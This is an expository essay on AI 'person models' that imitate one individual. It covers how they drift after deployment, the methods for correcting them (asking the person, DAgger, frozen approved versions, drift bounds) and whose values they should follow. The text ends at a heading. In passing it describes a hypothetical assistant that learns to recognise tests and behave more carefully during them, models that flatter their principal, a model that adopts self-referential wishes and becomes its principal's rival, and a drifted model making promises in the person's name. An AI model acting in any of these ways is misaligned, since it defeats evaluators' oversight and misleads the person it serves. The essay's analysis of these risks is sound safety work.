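# AI models of a specific person: how they drift after deployment and whose values they should follow

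## Models of a specific person and how they drift

A person model is an AI model built to reproduce the values, preferences, judgement and manner of one person, called the source person. Most current ones start from a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, and add material by or about the source person. Some only answer questions. Others have a mandate, meaning the authority to write or act in the source person's name, and some of these keep learning as they do so.

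Suppose a fisheries biologist trains a model of herself on fifteen years of her papers, reviews and letters, and it answers her mail for two years. Then a ministry official writes to ask whether she would support closing a cod fishery, and the model replies in her name that she would. She finds the reply a week later and rejects it. Two years of letters from conservation groups may have shifted the model. Her own view may have changed after a season of survey data that never passed through her inbox. Or the model may have been wrong about her view from the start, on a point nobody had raised before. The remedy depends on the cause. Resetting the model to its original version would undo the influence of the letters, but it would not reflect any change in her view, and it would restore any original mistake.

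### Building and using a person model

*AI YOU Town* (2026) distinguishes using a language model to simulate a real individual from using one to simulate a demographic persona, which represents a population group, or a character persona, which represents a fictional or public figure. The traits of these personas stay largely fixed, but a model of a real individual has to reflect that person's behaviour and preferences as they develop.

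The simplest way to build a model of a specific person is to put information about them in the prompt, the text that the model processes before it answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life and their views on society. The researchers then put the transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, in the prompt with an instruction to imitate that person. They did not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds.

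A prompt can hold only a limited amount of text, so retrieval keeps the person's letters and notes in an archive outside the model. For each new question, a search step finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. Before the biologist's model answered the ministry, the search step would find her old remarks on cod quotas.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The model predicts the person's text piece by piece, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that later predictions come closer to what the person wrote. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model, on speech transcripts marked for timing and rhythm, so that it would pick up how a person talks as well as what they say. Builders can combine the methods. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) explain in *Personalised LLMs and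 the risks of the digital twin metaphor* that fine-tuning supplies tone, style and preferences, while retrieval ties the answers to the available facts about the person.

Person models already have several uses. In social research they stand in for survey respondents, a use Park and colleagues built theirs to test. They also act as delegates, talking to people the source person has no time for. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, lets more than 1,000 employees consult a bot that draws on his interviews, writing and internal messages, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Job candidates may be next to use such delegates, according to Stoller's *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin to the first interview* (2026). Start-ups also make replicas of the dead from emails, photos and voice recordings, as described in CBS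 News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. For patients who have lost the capacity to decide, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model, fine-tuned on the patient's own data, to predict which treatment they would choose. Its prototype is unfinished, but another team has reported an early one.

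### Where later learning is kept

Continual learning is learning that continues after deployment. The choice that matters most for drift is whether the system stores what it learns in its weights or in text memory, a collection of notes and past messages kept outside the model.

After an exchange with a colleague, the biologist's model might add a dated note to its store: "Now favours closures where stocks are very low." The system can link the note to the exchange that prompted it, and if she deletes the note, the next reply will not use it. If the same exchange triggers a training step instead, she has no separate note to delete. The step changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and later exchanges change many of the same weights again. Those weights also encode her grammar, her courtesy to students and whatever else the model has learned. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI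 Agents* (2026) therefore rates weight updates as much harder to trace, expire and delete than records in an external store, and warns that repeated updates can turn passing feedback, or the model's own errors, into lasting behaviour. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), an operator can delete a row from a database table but has no such operation for a fact in a matrix of weights.

An operator can still return to a snapshot, a copy of the whole model saved on a particular date. This removes the bad lesson, but it also removes two years of good ones.

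The main reasons to put lessons in the weights are that such learning may carry over to situations unlike the one that produced it, and that the model can use it without first finding the right note. With text memory, automatic summaries can overwrite the records they condense. Even if the archive is complete, an old note can rank so low in search as the store grows that it never reaches the prompt, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls functional forgetting. A person model can therefore drift even if its weights don't change.

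For now, a person model usually stores what it learns as text. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most deployed agents rely on stores that people can inspect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) reports that the large commercial models do not learn from their conversations with users, and that developers change the weights between releases. A person model built on one of these commercial models can therefore shift either as its notes accumulate or when the developer replaces the underlying model.

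### Four gaps between model and person

Drift is change in a person model after deployment that affects how well it matches its source person. Deciding whether the complaint "it no longer sounds like her" is about drift requires distinguishing four gaps.

One is the model's error on day one, which can be larger than it looks. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models fill in questionnaires as a particular individual would, and found that a low average error does not show that they do, because many of the models gave answers close to those of people in general. A model of the biologist could agree with her on most subjects because most people do, and still miss her distinctive opinions.

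A model of a specific person can also drift after deployment, whether or not it keeps learning. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) measured how well language models maintain an assigned persona over long dialogues and found that they drifted back towards their default behaviour, even though the dialogues were well within the length the models could process. Those personas were assigned roles, and the drift happened within single conversations, so the result does not transfer directly to a model of a real person over two years. It does suggest that such a model may drift towards its default behaviour if nothing prevents it.

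The person being modelled also changes. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Some apparent change is only noise, since participants in Park and colleagues' study repeated just 79.5% of their survey answers after two weeks. But real change is common enough to matter, and it is hard to add to a model from outside. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models given information about time mostly recognised it, but that it had little effect on their answers for a given person. Telling a frozen model that two years have passed will therefore probably not bring it up to date.

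The biologist encounters the current gap between her and the model, which combines the other three. Suppose the model matched her on nine of ten yes-or-no questions at release, and any later changes fall on questions where the two had agreed.

| What happens in two years | Model's answers that change | Her answers that change | Mismatches at release | Mismatches now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
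| Neither changes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only she changes | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Only the model changes | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Both change, on the same questions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Both change, on different questions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

When only she changes, the model still gives the same ten answers it gave at release, but its fidelity, here the share of its answers that match hers, falls from nine in ten to six in ten.

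A model and the person it represents now disagree on a yes-or-no question if they disagreed at release and neither or both have since switched answers, or if they agreed at release and exactly one has switched. The current number of disagreements therefore isn't enough to determine who changed. For example, four disagreements are consistent with a model that has drifted and with one that hasn't. Distinguishing these cases requires a saved snapshot of the model and a dated record of the person's own answers.

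### The objection to "digital twins"

Companies and many researchers call these systems digital twins, a name that Annoni and colleagues think is misleading. In engineering, where the term comes from, a digital twin is a virtual model of a physical object that is continuously updated with data to match the original. A car dashboard that updates from the car's sensors qualifies, but a static three-dimensional model of the car does not, however precise it is. Since twins need not be exactly alike, Annoni and colleagues require only strong similarity, and they consider three ways to interpret it.

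Under the behaviourist reading, a model's outputs must pass as the person's own to that person or to people who know them well. The paper cites an experiment in which a model fine-tuned on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett fell short of this standard. Experts on Dennett and readers of a philosophy blog could largely tell his real answers from the model's. The representational reading also requires access to the information that made the person who they are, and coherent conduct across work, family and friendship. A model of the philosopher Derek Parfit trained only on his philosophy would know nothing of his photography. Records capture a small fraction of any life, and current systems struggle to stay consistent from one domain to another. The phenomenal reading also requires experience resembling the person's, which today's models almost certainly lack, according to the paper.

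They worry about accuracy of language, and also that relatives deciding for an incapacitated patient might defer to a system that mimics the patient, even when the relatives know something relevant that the system doesn't.

Some of the paper's arguments are stronger than others. The behaviourist verdict relies heavily on one experiment about one philosopher, published in 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since. The representational standard seems too high for many jobs, since a model that answers mail about fisheries can probably do without knowledge of the biologist's childhood. The argument most relevant to drift takes up only a few lines. Even a perfectly accurate model has to be accurate to some version of the person, and people change while a trained model stays the same. Continual learning might help by supplying new data, like the engineer's stream of readings from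 the turbine itself, but two years of incoming mail mostly record what other people wrote to the biologist.

The paper mentions other names, including "role-playing system" and "linguistic pattern engine", without settling on one. "Person model" has the modest advantage of describing what the builders are trying to do while leaving open how closely the model resembles the person.

### What to correct towards, and who decides

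Once the model and the person differ, someone has to decide whether to correct the model towards the person as she is now, as she was when she approved it, or as she would have become, or perhaps to leave it uncorrected. The source person is not the only candidate to make that decision. The Straits Times reports that the start-up Sensay plans AI versions of departing employees that would stay on as a kind of consultant. The principal in that case, meaning the party whose instructions and interests the model is supposed to serve, would presumably be the company.

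There are five views on how a model of a specific person should change after deployment and whose values it should follow. *Guardian Angels*, by Gwern, proposes that the model keep learning from the living person, who corrects it and answers its questions. A more cautious view would keep the version the person approved and reverse later changes unless she approves them too. A third would let the model change as the person would have, which requires reproducing her update rule (how she turns new experience into changed beliefs, values and habits) as well as the opinions she held on a given date. A more radical view is that a copy that has diverged far enough has its own values and should answer to itself. The fifth view is that neither the person nor the copy should decide alone, and that law, developers and the people the model affects should limit what it may become and what it may do in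 someone's name.

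## Keep learning from the living person

The biologist is alive, so the simplest way to learn whether she would support closing the cod fishery is to ask her. In *Guardian Angels* (2026), Gwern proposes a language model whose source and principal are the same person. It is trained on everything the person has written, acts for them, asks them when it is unsure, and then trains on the answer.

Time spent correcting a chatbot with frozen weights is mostly wasted, because the correction is lost when the session ends and the model can repeat the mistake. If the correction changes the weights, the principal should have to make it only once. Gwern also expects continued learning to ease the principal-agent problem, in which anyone hired to act for you has interests of their own, because an agent that has taken on its principal's values has less reason to work against the principal.

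Gwern's claim about drift is appealing largely because it is modest. It requires only that drift stay "slow and subtle enough to not matter too much" within one human lifetime, whereas much of the worry about "value drift" concerns AI systems that must keep their values stable while rewriting themselves many times. The model also needs no theory of what is good, because it can ask the biologist and so find out when she changes her mind. A model that checks in often may be slightly wrong most of the time, but it should rarely be badly wrong for long.

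Gwern rates confidence in the idea only as "possible". Gwern planned a first prototype for the summer of 2026, using a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters trained on about a gigabyte of Gwern's chat logs, essays and posts.

### From the log to the question

Continued learning starts with an append-only log, where the system can add entries but never changes old ones. The log holds all letters, commands, documents, questions and answers in chronological order. The operator can use it to train a fresh model whenever a better base model appears. Retraining from the log is also a better way to undo unwanted changes than restoring a snapshot, because an operator who suspects the conservation groups' letters could leave out only those letters.

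Dynamic evaluation adds new entries to the model's weights by fine-tuning it a little on each stretch of text as it arrives. *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as "memory in weights" and treats it as most important when the new text differs from the training data. Gwern finds this encouraging for people who write and think unlike the average of the internet.

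Updating the weights this way teaches a model less than the proposal needs. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) ran dynamic evaluation on current open models, making one small update to the later layers after every 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. Next-token prediction error over a document fell by 5–8% on models with standard attention, but by less than 1% on hybrid designs, which already carry a running memory of what they have read. Saka then hid most of a document and asked the models questions about it. Updating the weights on the whole document beforehand recovered none of the accuracy lost by hiding it, so the models had absorbed style and vocabulary but very little content.

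This result is mixed for a person model, which should learn the biologist's style, because her log consists largely of other people's letters. Saka reset the weights after each document, but a guardian angel would keep its updates, so training on everything it reads could shift its style towards that of her correspondents. A builder can avoid some of this by training only on the words she wrote.

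Opinions are harder to add. When Saka trained models directly on sentences stating facts, they recalled 30% of the facts in conversation, compared with 80% when the facts were in the prompt, and they lost 36 to 38 points on a test of school mathematics. Saka got much better results by putting a conclusion in the prompt, recording the judgments the model made with it, and training the model to make the same judgments without it. Accuracy came within a point of the version that still had the conclusion in its prompt, with no loss in mathematics. So if the biologist tells her model that she now favours closures where stocks are very low, the model should probably answer fifty sample letters with that sentence in its prompt and then be trained on the answers, rather than on the sentence itself. Gwern similarly suggests adding paraphrases, invented questions and commentary to the log, because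 models trained by plain fine-tuning tend to memorise text without drawing out what follows from it.

The system also uses replay, mixing a little old data, perhaps 5%, into each round of training so that the model does not forget what it learned earlier. Gwern considers this kind of forgetting largely solved for big models, though a commenter on the proposal pointed out that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still counts it as a major barrier.

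The system keeps several models trained on the same log and compares their predictions to decide when to ask the biologist. If they all predict that she would decline the ministry's request, the system sends the letter. If they disagree, it asks her. The operator can also use her answer to see which model predicted her best, and replace the worst with a newly trained one. But models built from the same base and trained on the same letters can share a mistake, in which case they agree and the system doesn't ask her.

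Besides settling doubtful cases, the questions can cover what the correspondence leaves out. A day's correspondence is mostly predictable. Fifteen years of it may never touch on how much hardship in a fishing village the biologist would accept to let a fish stock recover, but one good question would. Gwern's method for finding such questions is to have a model draft many, write several plausible answers to each, and choose the most interesting. The questions should be frequent at first and then fall to a few hard ones a day.

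A training step takes about twice as much computation as reading the same text, so dynamic evaluation, which does both, roughly triples the computing bill, and every extra model multiplies it again. Gwern suggests designing for a budget of more than $1,000 a month. Saka's lighter version, which updates only the later layers, took 1.34 to 1.49 times as long as ordinary reading.

### Why one mistake can become many

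The mathematical support for asking comes from imitation learning, the study of how a learner can come to act like an expert. Let *e* be the fraction of the model's replies that differ from the biologist's in situations taken from her own correspondence, and let *T* be the number of replies in a connected series, such as a long negotiation with the ministry.

Suppose the model concedes something in its tenth letter that she would never concede. The official builds on the concession, and the eleventh letter has to answer a situation that appears nowhere in her archive, because she would not have got into it. The error rate *e* doesn't measure how well the model handles such situations. In the worst case, every reply after the first mistake is also bad. The first mistake can come at any of *T* replies, with a chance of about *e* at each, and it can spoil up to *T* replies, so the expected number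 of bad replies is at most about *T* × *e* × *T*, or *T*²*e*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate this bound from earlier work and note that some problems do show quadratic growth.

With *e* = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the ceiling is 100² × 0.01 = 100 bad replies. So a model that is right 99 times in 100 on her own mail is not guaranteed to get any reply right in a series of a hundred, though it would normally do better. If the first error makes every later reply bad, reply number *t* is bad with probability 1 − 0.99^*t*, which adds up to about 37 bad replies in a hundred on average.

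| Replies in the series (*T*) | Expected bad replies if errors stay isolated (*Te*) | Expected bad replies if the first error spoils the rest | Ceiling (*T*²*e*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 10,000, so no guarantee at all |

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, as a remedy. The model first trains on the expert's records. Then it acts, and the expert states what she would have done in each situation it reached, including those it reached through its own mistakes. The model retrains on her answers together with all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats.

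In one test, the learner steered a kart in a racing game on a track it could fall off. Training on more laps by a human driver did not reduce the falls, since the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a bad position. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the ordinary learner kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free.

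DAgger guarantees an extra cost of at most about *uTe*, plus a constant. With *u* = 1 and the same numbers as before, *uTe* is 100 × 0.01 = 1, compared with 100 under the older bound.

Here *e* is the error of the best model available in the situations the learners reach, which may well be higher than the error on the biologist's own mail. *u* is the most that one wrong move can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the cost is the number of replies that differ from what she would have written at that point, *u* is at most 1. If the cost is the damage done, *u* depends on whether she can repair it. She can withdraw a clumsy sentence in the next letter, but a public promise to back the closure may affect everything that follows, in which case *u* is close to *T* and the bound rises back to 100. DAgger therefore offers much more protection against unfaithful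 replies than against irreversible ones.

### What the bounds assume

The model class, meaning every model that training could produce, has to contain one close to the person. If the best model in the class misjudges the biologist one time in ten, further questions will not bring the error rate below that.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic growth comes partly from how earlier researchers measured error. With the logarithmic loss, which language models normally minimise, learning from records alone can avoid this growth if the model class contains the expert. In that case, asking an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation brings no general improvement without further assumptions. But compounding errors return when the class cannot represent the expert, according to results summarised in *When Does On-Policy Interaction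 Help?* (2026). No language model can represent the biologist exactly, so the argument for asking is stronger than Foster and colleagues' result suggests. The reason is less comfortable than the one the proposal gives, because asking is most useful when the model cannot fully become the person, and it then leads only to the best available approximation.

The basic analysis also assumes that the expert answers consistently, but the repeat survey in Park and colleagues' study showed that people don't. If we crudely assume that one decision in five is a slip, only about two in ten billion records of 100 consecutive decisions would contain no slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that when a learner tries to match the expert without the slips, using only such records, the data it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the series.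 If the learner can ask the expert questions in the situations it reaches itself, the data needed grows only polynomially. Their version of the asking method also beat learning from records in a test on adding 31 numbers when they corrupted a fifth of the expert's steps.

This is probably the most encouraging theoretical result for the guardian angel, because it allows for the random slips real people make. But it assumes that the judgement behind them stays fixed. If the biologist opposed closures in her first year and favours them in her third, neither answer was a slip, and plain DAgger would train on both with equal weight. A builder could use the dates in the log to give recent answers more weight, but this would also give more weight to a passing mood.

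### How seldom the model can ask

Ross and colleagues ran DAgger with an answer for every step, which took around a thousand answers per lap of the kart track. Nobody will answer at that rate for two years of letters. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) formalizes the idea of asking only when the models disagree.

The learner keeps a large set of candidate models of the person, weighted by how well each has predicted her so far. For each possible action, it uses the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates gives. Suppose one candidate puts the chance that the biologist supports the closure at 0.9 and the chance that she declines at 0.1, while another puts them at 0.6 and 0.4. The learner takes the lower of the two values in each case, so it supports the closure with probability 0.6, declines with probability 0.1, and asks her with the remaining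 0.3. If both candidates gave 0.5 and 0.5, it would not ask, because they would agree on how uncertain her choice is.

Cohen and colleagues tried this on an invented travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 32,768 time steps, the learner questioned the agent an average of about 487 times, and no client left. Clients made requests on three steps in eight, so the learner asked a question in roughly 4% of the cases that needed a decision. The researchers also proved that the chance of a question shrinks towards zero over time, and that events that are very unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely with the learner in charge.

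The experiment guaranteed that the toy agent was one of the half-million candidates, but the authors concede that no computer model will match a real person exactly. Their proof allows the person to change, as long as some candidate describes how. The learner updates its beliefs only on the steps where the person chose the action, a rule worth copying whatever one thinks of the rest of the method. A guardian angel that trained on its own unreviewed letters would be treating its guesses as if they came from her, and its errors could then reinforce themselves.

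Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that when a single mistake can be irreparable, a learner in general must either keep asking forever or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is learnable in a standard technical sense, both the extra risk and the rate of questions can fall towards zero. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), has the learner act alone in situations close to ones the mentor has already answered and ask in the others. It is therefore reasonable to hope that routine mail will need only a few questions a day. I would also want a question before anything the biologist could not take back, even when the models agree.

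### Serving her preferences or having them

Gwern presents cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as the formal setting for this. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, which is whatever the human values. Only the human knows what that is, so the robot starts with a rough belief and improves it by watching and asking. The game doesn't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but doing so raises their shared payoff.

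An example from the paper shows why an archive is a poor source for learning someone's values. A human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Say the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that saw this would infer a clear preference for paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 but leads the robot to make 50 of each. Like the human working alone, the biologist wrote her old letters to get things done, and they may exaggerate her leanings in the same way.

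The game treats the human's values as fixed, which is awkward for a theory of drift. It also separates learning what a person wants from wanting it oneself, while the guardian angel combines the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that learns someone wants coffee in the morning should not start wanting coffee itself. Its goal is to serve the person, and it uses what it learns about them to do so.

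Gwern calls the model trustworthy because it shares its principal's values. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI alignment, replied that many values refer to the person who holds them. The biologist, for example, wants to keep control of her mailbox and get credit for her work. A model that faithfully copies those wishes may want the control and the credit for itself, which would make it her rival.

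The problem is small when the model writes letters, since "I" above her signature means her. It grows when the model plans and acts over long periods and has a situation of its own to care about. The natural fix is to return to the game, where the model predicts her preferences as well as it can and has the separate, fixed aim of serving her. That seems workable in principle, but it gives up part of the original argument, because her trust would then rest on that aim, which even a perfect likeness would not supply.

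### Better than her, or just agreeable

Gwern wants the model to produce what its principal would, "but with higher quality", with the stated goal of a hundredfold gain in productivity. The same commenter argued that this phrase hides most of the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what people intend. On this view, anyone who could make an imitation of a human smarter while keeping it loyal to the original, and without oddly distorting its values, would already have solved nearly all of that problem.

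The proposal partly addresses the difficulty of checking the model's work. Much of the improvement is meant to come from more drafts, more criticism and more searching through notes, with the principal judging the result. This is feasible for essays, since three a day would leave her 160 minutes to check each one. Gwern also says the scheme is not meant for supervising millions of superintelligent systems. Still, the imitation bounds cover only how closely the model matches the principal. They don't cover work beyond what she could have done, which is also the work she is least able to check.

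Once the biologist's approval becomes the measure of quality, the model may learn to flatter her. A builder can avoid this by having her answer a question before she sees the model's prediction, and rewarding the model for predicting her answer correctly. Another commenter, who had fine-tuned models on their own behaviour and found the results extremely biased, concluded that matching a person's wishes cannot be separated from sycophancy. That is too strong, because flattery would not raise the model's reward under this method. Gwern's plan to score the competing models on her answers could work this way, but it also includes training on drafts she has accepted, and a tired person easily accepts a pleasing draft. Even answers she gives before seeing a prediction lose some of their value if months of reading the model's letters have already shaped what she thinks.

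People's wishes also conflict, and asking them may not settle which one to serve. In the LessWrong discussion of Gwern's essay, one example is a believer losing faith, who would want help to stay at one time and help to leave at another. A gambler may want better odds this evening and also want to quit. One reply was to let users set such priorities themselves and revise the model's picture of them with their consent. The proposal itself leaves the principal to work out who they want to become. Both replies respect the person's authority, and they may be enough for a lapse of an hour or a day. But when the believer's answer changes over months, they give no reason to prefer one answer to another except that it is the latest.

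### When she can no longer answer

Every safeguard in this design depends on the biologist's reply. If she dies or loses the capacity to decide, the models can still give different answers to the ministry's next letter, but nobody can settle which is right. DAgger has no source of corrections, and the cooperative game no longer includes the only player who knew the payoff. Her relatives could answer in her place, but the model would gradually learn their judgement of her.

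A model can learn from the person it represents only while she is alive, and it may outlast her. If people still write to it after her death and it keeps training on its log, it will learn from everyone except her. The operator can instead stop the training on the day she stops answering, and keep the model as it was when she last corrected it.

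## Keep the approved version fixed

A more cautious operator would keep the model fixed from the start instead of stopping its training only when the biologist dies. On this second view, she reads a large sample of the model's letters, corrects what she dislikes, and approves one version, which answers her mail until she approves another. A version that has changed in the meantime should not write under her name, even if each change was small and she would have accepted it if asked.

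One reason to keep the approved version fixed is that people who consent to one use of their words have not consented to every later use. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) gives the example of someone who would let relatives read her diary after her death but would not want an AI system to use it to write new statements in her name. The biologist's approval of a particular model is more specific than handing over a diary, because she has seen what the model writes and her approval covers what she saw.

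The model may influence her approval, though. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 people to train an AI agent to decide for them about resuscitation in five imagined illnesses. The agent's recommendation matched the person's own choice in 56 of 75 cases. In nine others, participants had chosen the opposite but said the recommendation fitted them after they read the agent's reasoning. A person who approves a model after reading its arguments may be approving a view it has just given her. As with flattery, she can reduce this risk by answering the test letters herself before she reads the model's answers.

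### Why test results expire

Other people also rely on knowing which version they are dealing with. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explained in its January 2026 essay, developers now freeze a model before they evaluate and release it, so people use the same model that testers examined. If the weights keep changing in use, evaluators have "evaluated a product, but users consume a process".

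The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for good reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request, and because many of them have a legitimate purpose, it learns to usually give in. It may also learn to recognise the style of a test and behave more carefully during one. The original safety report no longer describes the assistant accurately, even though nobody has attacked it.

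The biologist's model could change in the same way. Suppose it passed a test by declining to sign petitions on her behalf. Campaigners then reply that she signed a similar petition in the past, and some are right. They thank the model when it signs, and if it trains on those exchanges, it may sign most petitions two years later.

Repeating the tests after every update would help, but in a 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan pointed out that current evaluations cost too much to run continually, and that a model given the same test repeatedly may adapt to it. One cheaper option is metamorphic testing, which checks whether answers stay consistent with one another. For example, a self-driving car should obey the traffic laws equally by day and by night, even after the laws change. The biologist's model should give the same view of a closure to a trawler owner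 and to a conservation group, and nobody needs to know her current view to check this. The test would catch a model that had learned to tailor its views to please its correspondents, but it would miss one that had moved to the same wrong view with everybody. Chan expects that such checks won't be enough on their own.

The essay's coding assistant is a thought experiment, so it shows how an evaluation could expire but not how quickly. Chan cites some evidence for the worry, a finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. A person model can drift through its notes alone, so the essay is too generous in exempting systems that only look things up in stored text because their weights stay the same. An approved version therefore has to include the notes, the instructions and the search step as well as the weights. An operator who rents a commercial model cannot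 guarantee that the same weights will remain available, because the developer may withdraw the model.

### Updating within limits

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes several remedies but concedes that none is fully developed. A drift bound would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the tested version, and would trigger a new evaluation if the model moved too far. Update logs would record what the model learned and when. Developers could also separate stable components, which hold the behaviour that must not change, from plastic ones that learn. Regulators could monitor the model continuously instead of certifying it once.

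An operator could combine these remedies into a compromise between a frozen model and one that learns freely. The operator keeps the approved snapshot and lets a working copy learn. A log that a person can read records each update and the letters that prompted it. After every batch of updates, both versions answer the same test questions. If too many answers differ, the operator stops the learning, examines the log, and if necessary resets the working copy to the snapshot.

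A limit on changed answers can miss gradual drift if the operator compares each version only with the one before it. Suppose there are 200 test questions and the operator allows 5% of the answers, or ten, to change. Ten updates that each change eight answers no earlier update changed will all pass, though together they change 80 answers, or 40%. If the operator compared each version with the approved snapshot instead, the second update would fail because 16 answers would have changed.

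Even then, the ten permitted changes could all concern cod, so the biologist might allow no unapproved changes on the subjects she cares about most. The limit also measures how far the model has moved from the snapshot, and her own views may have changed since then. If she has changed her mind on three questions in ten, a model that reflects her new views will exceed the limit, while one that keeps her old views will pass. When a model exceeds the limit, someone should therefore check with her before resetting it.

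Separating the stable parts from the changeable ones is hard. Chan borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a web of beliefs, in which experience easily changes the beliefs at the edge, while those at the centre, such as fundamental values, are harder to change. A builder might put the central beliefs in a module that training never changes, but the weights of an ordinary neural network aren't divided this way.

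The separation is easier when the stable part is a document. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes an agent that would act for someone after death. Nobody can change its signed will once the person dies, but its memory grows and its underlying model can be replaced with a better one. The agent "may become more capable; it may not become someone else". Its memory is a chain of records designed so that deleting or rolling back an entry leaves evidence. This is a speculative design project, and so far people have only drafted wills and rehearsed them in simulation.

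Hu and Long list drift in the model as an open problem even though the will stays the same, probably because a will has to be interpreted. One model might interpret "support sustainable fishing" as lowering quotas, while its replacement interprets it as closing the fishery. New facts can also change the outcome without any change in values. If the biologist approved the rule "close the fishery where stocks are very low", a new survey may properly lead the model to recommend a closure she never considered. This isn't drift, but it gives influence to whoever chooses which surveys the model receives.

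### What a reset restores and destroys

A reset restores the behaviour that the biologist approved and testers examined, so the test results apply again. It also erases what the working copy learned later, including what it promised other people. Suppose the copy agreed to write a student's reference by March and to keep a colleague's unpublished data confidential. The restored version would have no record of either promise, though both people are relying on the biologist's signature.

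The operator can avoid most of this damage by keeping a list of commitments outside the model and giving it to the restored version. But some commitments may be the reason for the reset. If the working copy drifted and promised the ministry that she would support the closure, the approved version inherits a promise it would never have made. Restoring the old weights doesn't release her from it. The ministry may have acted on the letter in good faith, so she needs to decide whether to keep, renegotiate or withdraw the promise, and the ministry needs to know what happened.

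### Consulting a stored copy

People could also use a snapshot to check a later version's values. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) developed this idea for institutions that might last millions of years. They assume artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) and ask whether an institution could use it to keep its original values. They argue that this is feasible, not that institutions should do it.

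Error-correcting codes and copies in many places can keep a digital file intact for an extremely long time, but they do not stop a working system from changing its values as it learns. The proposal is therefore to store whole minds, either emulated human brains or AI systems that have discussed many borderline cases with the founders. An institution could start up a stored mind and ask it about a technology the founders never imagined, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible.

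For an important decision, the institution would start several fresh copies and give each a different summary of the situation, with the arguments in a different order. The copies could advise on how to brief further copies, and then compare their conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues name three signs that a later version has drifted: its wishes clearly contradict the original values; a fair summary of its reasoning convinces an original copy that the later version has broken a rule the original never wanted broken; or its judgement depends on something irrelevant, such as which argument it heard first.

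Suppose that in 2045 the biologist's current model supports reopening the cod fishery, and its operator consults the copy from 2026. Somebody has to tell that copy what has happened since. The fishing industry could accurately report that the cod have recovered further north, while conservationists could accurately report that surveys there are sparse. If copies briefed by each side reach the same answer, the framing probably didn't determine it. If they disagree, whoever chooses the summary effectively chooses the answer. Letting the copies design the briefing helps only partly, because someone still has to brief the copies that design it.

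Adding more copies won't necessarily help either. If each of five copies had an independent 10% chance of error, a majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But copies of one snapshot are even less independent than Gwern's separately trained models.

A copy from 2026 would also struggle to judge a world it has never seen. A short briefing would leave out most of nineteen years of marine science, but a long one would expose the copy to the same experience that may have changed its successor. Finnveden and colleagues recognise this difficulty and say that whether a change is drift or a proper response to new information depends on the goal. An institution that feared drift enough could avoid the troubling question, choose a safe option that was not the best, or even halt philosophical inquiry.

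That might preserve a constitution, but it suits a person badly. The biologist might reach a conclusion at fifty that she would have rejected at thirty, for good reasons that no summary could have conveyed to her then. If the earlier version objects, we learn that something has changed, but not whether the change was growth or corruption. Today's person models are also much less complete than the stored minds in the proposal, since their builders work from letters or a two-hour interview. It is more realistic to apply Gwern's rule to the old and new versions, and ask the biologist when they disagree. She then makes the judgement, using the stored copy as evidence.

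### Replicas of the dead

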